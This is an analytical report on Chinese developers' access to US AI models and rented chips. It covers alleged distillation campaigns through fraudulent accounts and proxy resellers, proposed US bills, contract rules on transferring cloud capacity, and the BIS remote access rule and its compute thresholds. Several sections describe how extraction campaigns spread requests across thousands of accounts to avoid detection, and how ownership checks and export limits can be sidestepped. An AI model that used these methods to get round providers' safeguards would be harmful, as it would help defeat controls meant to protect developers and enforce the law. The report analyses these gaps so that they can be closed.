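OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (AFP, in Free Malaysia Today, 2025). OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, in The Straits Times). Google seems to have a similar rule, since it exchanges information with OpenAI and Anthropic about attempts to copy models that breach their terms (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba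 of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, Bloomberg).

Customers can also buy a model through a cloud company's marketplace, where the developer's limits still apply. Anthropic's (2024) March 2024 terms for Claude on Google Cloud allow customers and their users to work only in supported countries. A customer's copy of Anthropic's terms for Amazon's Bedrock service contains the same sentence. The ownership test applies to these customers too, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. It may be harder to apply to them because the cloud company usually opens the account and sends the bills. Chinese institutions' tender documents showed in 2024 that they had already obtained Amazon accounts through local intermediaries.

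### Resellers and account networks

Most of the public evidence about resold access comes from disputes over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor collects their models' answers in bulk for the same purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

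Anthropic made a larger accusation in a 10 June letter to two US senators. It said operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Accounts | Evidence that Anthropic described |
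|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Account data and infrastructure; timing that fitted its product plans |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Similarity to the earlier campaigns |

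Anthropic says the three developers it named in February gained access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models. These services spread requests over many accounts, some with Anthropic and others with cloud companies, and replace any account a provider closes. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Proxy services are intermediaries, like resellers of computing time, but they may hold rights under thousands of small contracts instead of one large one.

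In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It describes a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and services that combine several developers' models and remove information about the user. It also reports that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI to the companies Anthropic had named and said all six had been extracting output since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

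The Alibaba campaign spread 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a keen programmer could easily match, so a limit on each account's use would probably have caught very little. Moonshot's accounts were much busier, with more than 3,000 exchanges each if there were fewer than a thousand of them. Anthropic says it recognises extraction by comparing accounts. A request for expert data analysis looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

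Extraction campaigns can change course quickly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, shortly after releasing a new Claude model. Within 24 hours of the release, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. According to the agencies, MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development rather than training.

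Some users can be identified without a developer's records because they publish what they did. For its report in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 in a similar way in April 2025. The real user is clear from these papers, but they are a poor guide to covert campaigns, whose organisers have no reason to publish.

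### How strong the accusations are

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports. In private, Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

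The identification of the companies rests largely on records that outsiders cannot inspect. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, points out that the evidence so far has come from the accusers' own analysis, and proposes that an independent body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation learn to verify extraction itself. Anthropic said, though, that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Matching account data to named researchers is fairly strong evidence of who was using Claude, if Anthropic has described it accurately, but weaker evidence that their company's management ordered the work or that the outputs were used to train a particular model.

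The agencies' advisory says DeepSeek extracted material from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers as a free download, so Moonshot would not have needed an account to use it. Neither point undermines the wider accusation, but an investigator should not treat the lists as a precise record.

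There is less public evidence for the accusation against Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The September advisory repeated the claim. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about three and a half weeks when Kratsios spoke. The MiniMax case suggests that Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time, but it could probably have used the data only in the late stages of K3's training.

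Critics also dispute what is wrong with the practice. CyberScoop notes that American developers built their own models largely on other people's work, often without permission, and Fedasiuk acknowledges that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books. Fedasiuk argues that the real offence is fraud. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable because anyone who receives a model's answers can turn them into training data. However, using false identities and systems built to get round security controls may break US computer-fraud and wire-fraud laws. Model outputs alone cannot be copyrighted because no human wrote them, so Fedasiuk considers trade-secret law a better fit than claims of intellectual property theft.

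Nobody has settled how much the extraction helped. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. Fedasiuk mostly agrees with them and expects that stopping extraction would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

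### Bills to make extraction a public offence

Congress has considered government penalties for some breaches of developers' terms. Eastland reported that in June 2026 Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to have improperly used American models' output for training. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from July. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the act.

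The main objection to the House bill is that it relies on terms of service. Each developer writes its own terms and can change them at any time, so two companies could do the same thing with different developers' models and only one would face federal sanctions. The critics 何 cites want the bill to cover only cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, because the bill might otherwise let the government rely on developers' accusations.

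A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and to develop voluntary standards for detecting them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. For now, the executive branch can use its existing powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for industrial-scale covert extraction.

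### Why model access is harder to police than rented chips

The remote access rule can exempt small rentals because a small cluster is of limited use for training a leading model. Access to a hosted model has no obvious size threshold. Each account in the Alibaba campaign was small and came from a pool that a proxy service could refill. Closing one account barely affects the real user, whereas losing a rented cluster can stop a training run and leave the customer looking for another data centre.

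The benefits of model access also last longer than those of rented chips, because a customer that loses its account keeps every answer it has already received. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers pay once for a difficult answer and then reuse it in training. The Shanghai researchers turned their selection of answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples, which they could reuse without going back to OpenAI. Detecting extraction after six weeks may therefore protect later models but do little about the data already taken. A company still has to train a model on that data, however, and Anthropic argues that chip restrictions limit how much of it the company can use.

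### What ownership checks catch and miss

Anthropic's ownership test works best against a company that signs up under its own name. It cannot be applied to an account held under a false identity. When the customer is a proxy service, the test can identify the service's owner but not the users whose requests it passes on. It also misses employees who use personal subscriptions for work, and fuller KYC checks would catch only some of them.

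Even perfect checks on account holders would not detect the sale of saved conversations. Foreign developers have been buying records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In these cases the account holder really is the user, and the developer training on the outputs never connects to the model. The model's provider could still act against the seller if its terms covered the sale, but the log-in records would look normal.

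The same test excludes companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a Chinese group buys 60% of a European manufacturer that uses Claude to answer customers' emails. The manufacturer's staff and work do not change, but it must find another AI supplier. Anthropic's concern about legal pressure from China applies to this company in principle, although the risk seems much lower than for an AI laboratory. Anthropic's rule ignores that difference, which makes it simpler to apply.

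Checks on behaviour burden a wider group of customers. If a developer had 100 million users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would cast suspicion on 100,000 innocent people, four times the number of accounts in the Alibaba campaign. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent users most often exploited those routes, so honest students and researchers now face more checks than other customers. The US agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected extractors. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers and might never learn why.

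The June shutdown was an extreme case of wrongful exclusion, because businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. General access did not return until 1 July.

### Models that users can download

A developer that lets customers run their own copy of a model has fewer ways to find or stop the real user. It can limit the licence to certain territories or kinds of user, and require licensees to include those limits in any sublicence they grant to others. If it has only a few business customers, it at least knows whom to ask about a leak. Once the weights are on a public website, anyone can obtain them without a sublicence, and the developer may not know that a barred company has a copy. It may still have a claim against that company for unlicensed use.

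The same difficulty arises when a company extracts a capability from a hosted model and releases it in an open one. If the US accusation against Moonshot is right, people who download its open model K3 benefit from Claude's outputs without having a contract with Anthropic or breaking its terms. The United States could sanction Moonshot, but as Fedasiuk notes, nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

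## What contracts say about transfer

A company that holds a contract right can usually pass it to someone else without asking the other party. Cloud contracts commonly restrict this freedom, and their wording determines whether a forbidden transfer has no effect or only makes the holder liable for damages. Export controls apply separately, so a transfer can need both the provider's consent and a government licence.

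### Transfers that need no permission

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law written by legal scholars. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Assignment of Contract Rights*, the *Restatement* lets the holder of a contract right assign it unless the change would materially alter the other party's duty, add to its burden or risk, or make the contract worth less to it. A statute, public policy or the contract itself can also prevent an assignment.

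The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that US states adopt as statute, has much the same rule for sales of goods in section 2-210. Its official comments, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, describe assignment as a normal part of such contracts. Renting computing time is a service, so section 2-210 applies to it only by analogy.

Suppose again that B has reserved chips and wants A to have them. Running 1,000 chips for A costs the provider about the same as running them for B, so the default rule would normally allow the assignment. But if A is a D:5 company, the provider may need a government licence to serve it. A court would probably count that as a material increase in the provider's burden or risk, so the assignment could fail even if the contract had no clause on transfers.

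If B assigns its contract to A, B remains liable for the duties it hands over under New York's version of section 2-210 (New York State Senate, *Delegation of Performance; Assignment of Rights*, 2014). The provider can still bill B if A does not pay, and it may also demand assurances from A.

Unless the circumstances suggest otherwise, the same section treats a ban on assigning "the contract" as a ban on handing over duties only. B's main duty is to pay and its main right is to use the chips, so a ban worded this way could stop A from taking over the payments but not the use of the chips.

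### Forbidden transfers that still take effect

New York law, which governs CoreWeave's standard terms and many other commercial contracts, makes a forbidden transfer hard to undo. Judge Halligan restated the rule for the state's highest court in *Herman Brettler v. Allianz Life Insurance Company of North America* (2023). An assignment made despite a ban is void only if the contract provides for that in clear language and the "plainest words". Otherwise the assignment is valid, and the other party can claim only damages for the breach.

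The case concerned a life insurance policy under which an assignment would be effective "upon Notice". A family trust had sold the $8 million policy and later took it back without telling the insurer. The court held that the trust could not sue the insurer, because it had given no notice, but that the agreement between the trust and the previous owner was still valid.

A New York State trial court acknowledged in a 2024 decision that it is not always easy to tell whether a transfer is void or only a breach of contract. The contract in that case required the other side's written permission, and the parties disagreed about the effect of a transfer made without it.

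English law is stricter. In *Linden Gardens* (1993), the House of Lords held that an assignment made in breach of a ban did not give the new holder the contractual rights, according to The Independent's *Assignment of building contract ineffective*. A ban in an English contract therefore does not need the word "void" to have this effect.

| What the contract provides | Can A demand service? | What the provider can do |
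|---|---|---|
| Nothing about transfer | Yes, unless the change burdens the provider | Bill B if A does not pay |
| No transfer without consent (New York law) | Usually | Claim damages from B |
| Any transfer without consent is void (New York law) | No | Refuse to serve A |
| Transfer takes effect on notice (New York law) | Only after notice | Refuse to serve A until notice arrives |
| No transfer without consent (English law) | No | Refuse to serve A |

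A clause that declares assignments "void" still has limits. Weil's *What Assignments Do Broad Anti-Assignment Clauses Not Prohibit?* describes a 2021 federal decision, applying Delaware law, that let a company assign its claim for damages despite such a clause. More importantly for an investigator, a void assignment gives A no legal claim to the compute, but A can still use it if B shares its account and the provider does not notice.

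### Payments can pass even when the chips cannot

A neocloud that borrows to buy chips may pledge its customers' future payments to the lender. Section 9-406 of the UCC, in the New York State Senate's *Discharge of Account Debtor; Notification of Assignment; Identification and Proof of Assignment* (2025), generally overrides contract terms that would prevent this, so a customer cannot use a ban on assignment to block the transfer or treat it as a breach. Once the customer receives proper notice, it must pay the lender.

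The right to use the chips is treated differently. Section 9-408, *Restrictions on Assignment of Promissory Notes* (New York State Senate, 2014), lets a borrower offer a contract or licence as security despite a ban on transfer. But if the ban would otherwise be effective, the lender cannot use the right, assign it or enforce its security against it, and the provider does not have to serve the lender.

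These rules help interpret payment records. If a neocloud asks its customers to pay a bank instead, it has probably borrowed against its income. A change in who pays for the chips deserves more attention, because the new payer may be the real user.

### The published terms of three providers

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), makes any transfer of its customer agreement void without its prior written consent. Customers may not resell the service or sell their log-in credentials. They are responsible for their end users and must suspend anyone they find breaking the terms.

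But AWS has given much of its consent in advance. Under AWS's (2024) account transfer requirements, a customer can transfer its account to another company by giving it control of the main log-in. The account must have no unpaid balance, and the new holder must accept AWS's terms and enter its own billing and contact details. There are exceptions for government bodies and for AWS's Indian business, but no condition concerns the new holder's headquarters or ultimate parent.

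The new holder takes on the customer agreement's trade warranty, a promise that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a government list of restricted parties. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that is not on any such list could truthfully make that promise, and AWS would not learn about the parent from the warranty. The agreement would still separately require the subsidiary to comply with export law.

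Google Cloud's terms forbid use that breaches export control laws, according to ConductAtlas. Redress Compliance's *Google's default Section 14.3 pre-authorizes assignment only to an Affiliate* (2026) explains that customers may assign the contract without Google's consent only to an affiliate. Redress advises Google's customers on negotiating, so it has a commercial reason to stress this restriction. Redress also treats a sale of the customer's shares as needing consent, but some American courts might not require it unless the contract does so explicitly.

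CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), the public terms of a large American neocloud, forbid customers from renting out, leasing or otherwise transferring their rights. The customer's licence is non-transferable, but the terms do not make a forbidden transfer void, which matters because they are governed by New York law. The customer warrants that it is not on a US list of prohibited parties or located in a country under comprehensive sanctions. This warranty does not cover the customer's owners, and China is not under comprehensive sanctions.

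| Subject | AWS | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer without consent | Void, but AWS consents in advance to most account transfers | Allowed only to affiliates | Forbidden, but not expressly void |
| Resale | Forbidden unless AWS authorises it | Authorised resellers report their customers | Forbidden unless CoreWeave authorises it |
| Sale of the customer company | Not covered by the assignment clause | Needs consent, according to Redress Compliance | No clause |
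| Warranty or rule on trade restrictions | Covers listed owners as well as the customer | Bars use that breaches export law | Covers the customer only |

Large reservations often have negotiated contracts. In CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, Meta warrants that it has identified itself accurately and given no inaccurate information about its end users. Any Meta affiliate can order services under the agreement and becomes bound by its terms when it does. This is convenient for an ordinary corporate group, but similar wording in a contract with ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would let the Chinese parent use the capacity without any assignment. The terms of Crusoe, another neocloud, go further and allow end users to include affiliates' employees and "other authorized third parties".

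### Buying the company that holds the contract

The usual gap in a ban on assignment is the sale of the customer itself. If A buys all of B's shares, B is still the customer and has assigned nothing. *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (on Midpage) cites a 1970 Delaware decision that a share purchase is not by itself an assignment by operation of law, a transfer that happens automatically through a legal event such as a merger.

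In the *Meso Scale* case, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended this protection to a reverse triangular merger, in which a subsidiary set up by the buyer merges into the target company. The buyer then owns the target, which keeps its contracts. The court ruled in 2013 that this did not breach a ban on assignment "by operation of law or otherwise", according to Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent* describes the decision as reassuring for buyers and a warning to people who draft licences.

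A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in 1991. *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* held that the same kind of merger required the software owner's consent under federal copyright law, even though the licence did not mention a change of control. Gibson Dunn (2011) notes that the Delaware court gave that decision little weight in an earlier ruling in *Meso Scale*, partly because it was unreported and not binding. *SQL Solutions* may still matter for a model licence that comes with a copy of the model, if copyright protects the copy, but it is much less helpful to a provider that only rents out chips.

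A change-of-control clause avoids the argument by treating a sale of the customer as a transfer. A clause limited to B's direct shareholders would not cover a sale of B's parent, and one that refers only to shares would not cover a move of the company's headquarters to China without a change of owners. A drafter concerned with D:5 companies should therefore refer to the headquarters of both the customer and its ultimate parent.

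### Clauses that close the gaps

A requirement for consent to transfer works only if the provider uses it to find out who is taking over the contract. AWS's standing consent shows how giving consent can become routine. The clause also has to cover lending log-ins, resale and running another company's work, because an intermediary can do all of these without assigning anything.

A provider can try to reach the users behind B by requiring B to impose the same duties on its own customers. This is often called a flow-down clause. The provider has no contract with those customers, so it generally depends on B to enforce the duties. Under CoreWeave's public terms, when CoreWeave authorises resale, "Customer" means the reseller, so the warranty about prohibited parties covers the reseller and not the company using the chips. AWS's terms require the customer to suspend end users only once it becomes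 aware of a violation, which is little help against an intermediary that avoids asking.

Customer reporting is a useful addition to transfer restrictions. Revolgy resells Google Cloud, and its *Google Cloud Platform Specific Terms* allow it to tell Google each customer's name and the country and postal code of the customer's headquarters. Those details would reveal a customer based in Beijing, but a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary would appear as a Singapore company unless the report also named its ultimate parent.

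A requirement to report ownership changes is most likely to fail when the customer wants to hide the change. The staff who manage the cloud account may also not know about a sale several levels up the ownership chain. Requiring notice before the sale, with a right to suspend service until the provider has checked the buyer, is safer than requiring it 30 days afterwards. The provider can also require a new ownership statement every year, so that a customer who stays silent eventually breaches the contract.

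Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends audit rights, suspension and termination triggers, and a duty to cooperate with government end-use checks. It also warns that no single measure is enough in every case. An audit of B may reveal B's invoices and customer list, but it won't cover A's files unless A has also agreed to the audit. The contract should also require B to keep access records, because an audit can take weeks to arrange and log-ins can change hands overnight.

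AWS can suspend a customer immediately if its use could expose AWS to liability, and can terminate immediately to comply with the law or a government request. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta is narrower. It allows suspension in response to a government demand or order, but whether a general regulation such as the remote access rule would count is debatable. The clause on termination for cause covers breach and insolvency, but not a change in the law. CoreWeave could probably rely instead on both parties' duty to obey the law, or on the clause that excuses failures caused by acts of government, but an express right to terminate would avoid a dispute. Datasection reportedly obtained such a right in its contract for Tencent's chips.

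These clauses depend on honest information. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns data centres not to "take false comfort" in standard clauses and signed statements, which cannot by themselves outweigh other signs of a violation. Conflicting laws may also prevent customers in China from acknowledging in a contract that US export controls apply to them. Morgan Lewis suggests that each party instead promise to share accurate information that the other needs to comply with its own laws. This avoids endorsing US law, but the firm concedes that it makes the contract less certain.

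### Rules from chip sellers and lenders

Some restrictions reach neoclouds through their suppliers. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. After the remote access rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to CNBC.

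The accounts of Nvidia's limit differ on what it measures. Tom's Hardware refers to a share of business, while Stan describes a refusal to sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. A neocloud whose Chinese customers paid higher prices could pass a chip test but fail a revenue test. Nscale, which earned most of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, would have failed a revenue test if the subsidiary counted as Chinese.

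Nvidia's limit is also a poor substitute for the legal one. A neocloud with 10,000 chips could rent 4,000 to a Chinese company and stay below Nvidia's limit of half, although that is about 12 times the number that triggers the licence requirement. Nvidia's limit would also stop a neocloud with 200 chips from renting 150 to a Chinese start-up, which is below the legal threshold. The sellers' total ban is simpler to apply, but it excludes small customers that the government has chosen not to restrict.

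A seller's main sanction is to refuse the next order. This is a serious threat to a neocloud that plans to grow, but much less so to a company that already has all the chips it wants. The new restrictions still seem to be affecting the market. Stan reports that thousands of B300 chips have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and that B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month.

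Lenders also have reason to tighten their terms, as banks did after Megaspeed lost its space at Bridge Data Centres. Morgan Lewis notes that US export rules forbid anyone to finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. A loan condition can influence a landlord that never buys a chip, because a landlord that breaches it may have to repay the loan early. But the lender still depends on what the landlord knows about its tenant's customers.

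### A five-year contract that changes hands in year two

Suppose B, a Singapore company, reserves 1,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for five years at $3 per chip per hour, close to Datasection's price. The contract is worth about $131 million. After 18 months, B no longer needs the chips and wants A to take over the remaining $92 million. New York law governs the contract, which forbids transfer without consent but does not make a forbidden transfer void.

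If A is a Japanese company with no Chinese parent, a novation is the cleanest solution. B gives the provider A's name, headquarters and ultimate parent, the provider checks them, and all three companies sign. A then gives its own warranties, and B has no further liability. If B assigns the contract without asking the provider, A probably acquires the right anyway. The provider can claim damages from B, but its loss may be very small if A pays on time.

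The price A offers can help explain why it wants the contract. If rents have fallen by 7% since B signed, A should offer about $2.79 per hour, and B would have to cover the difference, roughly $6.4 million over the remaining term. An offer above $3 in a falling market would be odd. A may need a large block of chips at once, or it may be unable to rent them under its own name.

Suppose A is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The reservation is about three times the size that triggers the licence requirement, so the provider cannot serve A without a government licence, whatever New York law says about the assignment. A licence B already held would not pass to A with the contract. If B keeps the contract and lends A its log-ins, the provider has no assignment to approve or refuse and has to rely on its clauses about resale and end users.

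The Chinese group could also buy B. The account name, the chips and the bank that pays the bills might all stay the same, but B would become a D:5 company on the day of the sale. If the contract has no change-of-control clause, the sale would not break the ban on transfer, and B may have no duty to tell the provider.

How much the provider could lose by ending the contract affects how closely it examines a new owner. Under terms like CoreWeave's with Meta, a customer whose breach ends the contract owes all the remaining fees, less whatever the provider earns by renting the chips to someone else. If the provider found a new customer immediately at $2.79, B would owe about $6.4 million, and each idle month would add about $2 million. If the contract allowed B to sell itself, the sale may not be a breach, and B may owe nothing. The provider would then bear those losses, which gives it a reason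 to overlook the new owner unless the contract makes B pay in that case too.

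## Testing a transfer of compute against US export controls

A transfer that the contract allows may still need a government licence. Under BIS's remote access rule, in the new section 744.24 of the EAR, this depends on the chips, the location of the data centre, the company that benefits, the amount of computing power and what the supplier or operator knew. The rule has one exception, for systems that recommend products or content. A rental that needs no licence under this rule may still be barred, because BIS now interprets an older control as covering some smaller rentals.

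### Which chips, and in which data centres

The rule covers advanced chips in export category 3A090, computers that contain them in category 4A090, and the associated software and technology. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists nine further categories, all ending in ".z", for other products that contain comparable chips. The rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, according to Morrison Foerster. It does cover Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips and AMD's MI325X.

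Most of these chips are made in Asia, but this makes little difference because BIS has kept an earlier rule that extends US controls to certain foreign-made chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip stays under US control after it is built into a foreign server. US law often disregards a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but not when the company knows about the prohibited use.

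Section 744.24 applies only if the data centre is outside the United States. National Law Review infers this because the EAR define a transfer (in-country) as a change within a foreign country, and a chip in a US data centre has not been exported. So a Chinese company could rent 100 racks in Texas without triggering the section, but not five in Norway. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

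WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for data centres that US-headquartered companies run abroad, so it would have applied to Oracle's planned lease to Tencent in South-East Asia.

### Who benefits from the compute

The restricted customer is a D:5 company, meaning one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a Group D:5 country. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, while the National Law Review article gives 22, so a compliance officer should check the current list in the regulations.

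Law firms also describe the customer test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies merely located in a D:5 country, which would cover a German carmaker's sales office in Shanghai. BIS's own summary refers only to headquarters, so the office would not count if it is just a branch of the German company. A separate subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai would count under either description, despite its German parent. A Chinese engineer working for a British company in London does not make the company a D:5 company.

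The rule also covers compute supplied "for" a D:5 company. According to the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, a data centre may need to look into a customer from outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a D:5 company, helps train them or provides models to it. A Singapore firm that rents chips in Japan to train a model for a Beijing client therefore falls within the rule, even if nobody in Beijing accesses the chips.

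Providing models is a much wider category than training them. Suppose the Singapore firm rents 100 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each holding 72 B200 chips, and sells access to its own model. If Chinese companies send 2% of the requests, the data centre might count two racks, about 5.2 million TPP, or all 100, about 259 million. The preamble's wording allows either method. Counting only the Chinese share seems closer to the rule's stated focus on significant volumes of compute, but the data centre cannot measure that share without the Singapore firm's records. Access to a hosted model can now raise an export control question when the model runs on chips abroad.

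### How much compute counts

The access requires a licence when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplying by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100's TPP of 15,832 is equivalent to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The TPP estimates in this table come from the National Law Review article.

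| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units that stay under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 |

Four GB200 racks total about 10.4 million TPP and five total about 13.0 million. An operator that replaced a Chinese customer's four GB200 racks with four GB300 racks would raise the customer's total to 15.6 million. The operator would then need a licence, even if the contract still specified four racks.

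The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy without a licence. That allowance counted shipments, whereas the new threshold counts access.

TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once but not for how long. A Chinese company that rents four racks for five years gets about 200 times as much computation as one that rents five racks for a week, yet only the second rental exceeds the threshold. The threshold still makes it hard to train a leading model. A customer at exactly 12 million TPP can perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. It would need more than four years to reach the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models, and real training runs are slower. The customer could easily train smaller models and run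 finished ones.

The threshold applies to the compute that D:5 companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. It is less clear whether the compute of two unrelated Chinese customers is added together. If each rents three GB200 racks, each has 7.8 million TPP and together they have 15.6 million. WilmerHale says the calculation covers the access that "companies" within the rule receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten, however, advises data centres to track compute for each customer group. Until BIS clarifies this, adding the customers together is safer.

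Shared clouds raise a similar difficulty because a customer might be able to reach thousands of chips while using only a few at a time. The rule refers to access rather than use, so an operator that relies on low usage figures should also cap how many chips the customer can reach.

Splitting a rental between buildings does not avoid the threshold if the buildings are "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be purely digital, so three racks in Johor and two in Tokyo count as five if the operator runs the sites as one pool. Large cloud companies usually connect their sites, so Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the compute that serves D:5 companies from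 the rest.

Linked sites can also include one in the United States. If a Chinese customer has three racks in Texas and three in Japan, and the two sites work as a single pool, it has 15.6 million TPP in total but only 7.8 million abroad. Section 744.24 does not restrict the Texas racks, but they might still count towards the Japanese site's total because the definition does not mention borders.

### What the supplier or operator knew

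The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Awareness of a high probability that a Chinese customer is involved is enough, even if the supplier has not seen a contract. If a data centre fails to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to have known. BIS can also notify a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, after which the company cannot argue that it did not know.

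Morrison Foerster notes that the relevant time is that of the transaction. A supplier that sells 20 racks to a Japanese data centre in March, after proper checks, does not break the rule if the data centre signs up a Chinese customer in June. The supplier's next sale may need a licence, however, because section 744.24 concerns items going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" too much compute to D:5 companies. On a literal reading, once the Chinese customer has five racks, new racks for the same data centre need a licence even if the operator intends them for a Japanese bank.

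One contract transfer could therefore interrupt supplies for all of a data centre's customers. That helps explain why chip sellers have reportedly refused to supply neoclouds that serve any Chinese companies, although the law allows small rentals.

INF Tech's rental in Indonesia is a good example of a supplier knowing about the end user before a sale, because the server maker Aivres had helped the buyer find its Chinese customer. A supplier in the same position today could hardly claim it didn't know the end use.

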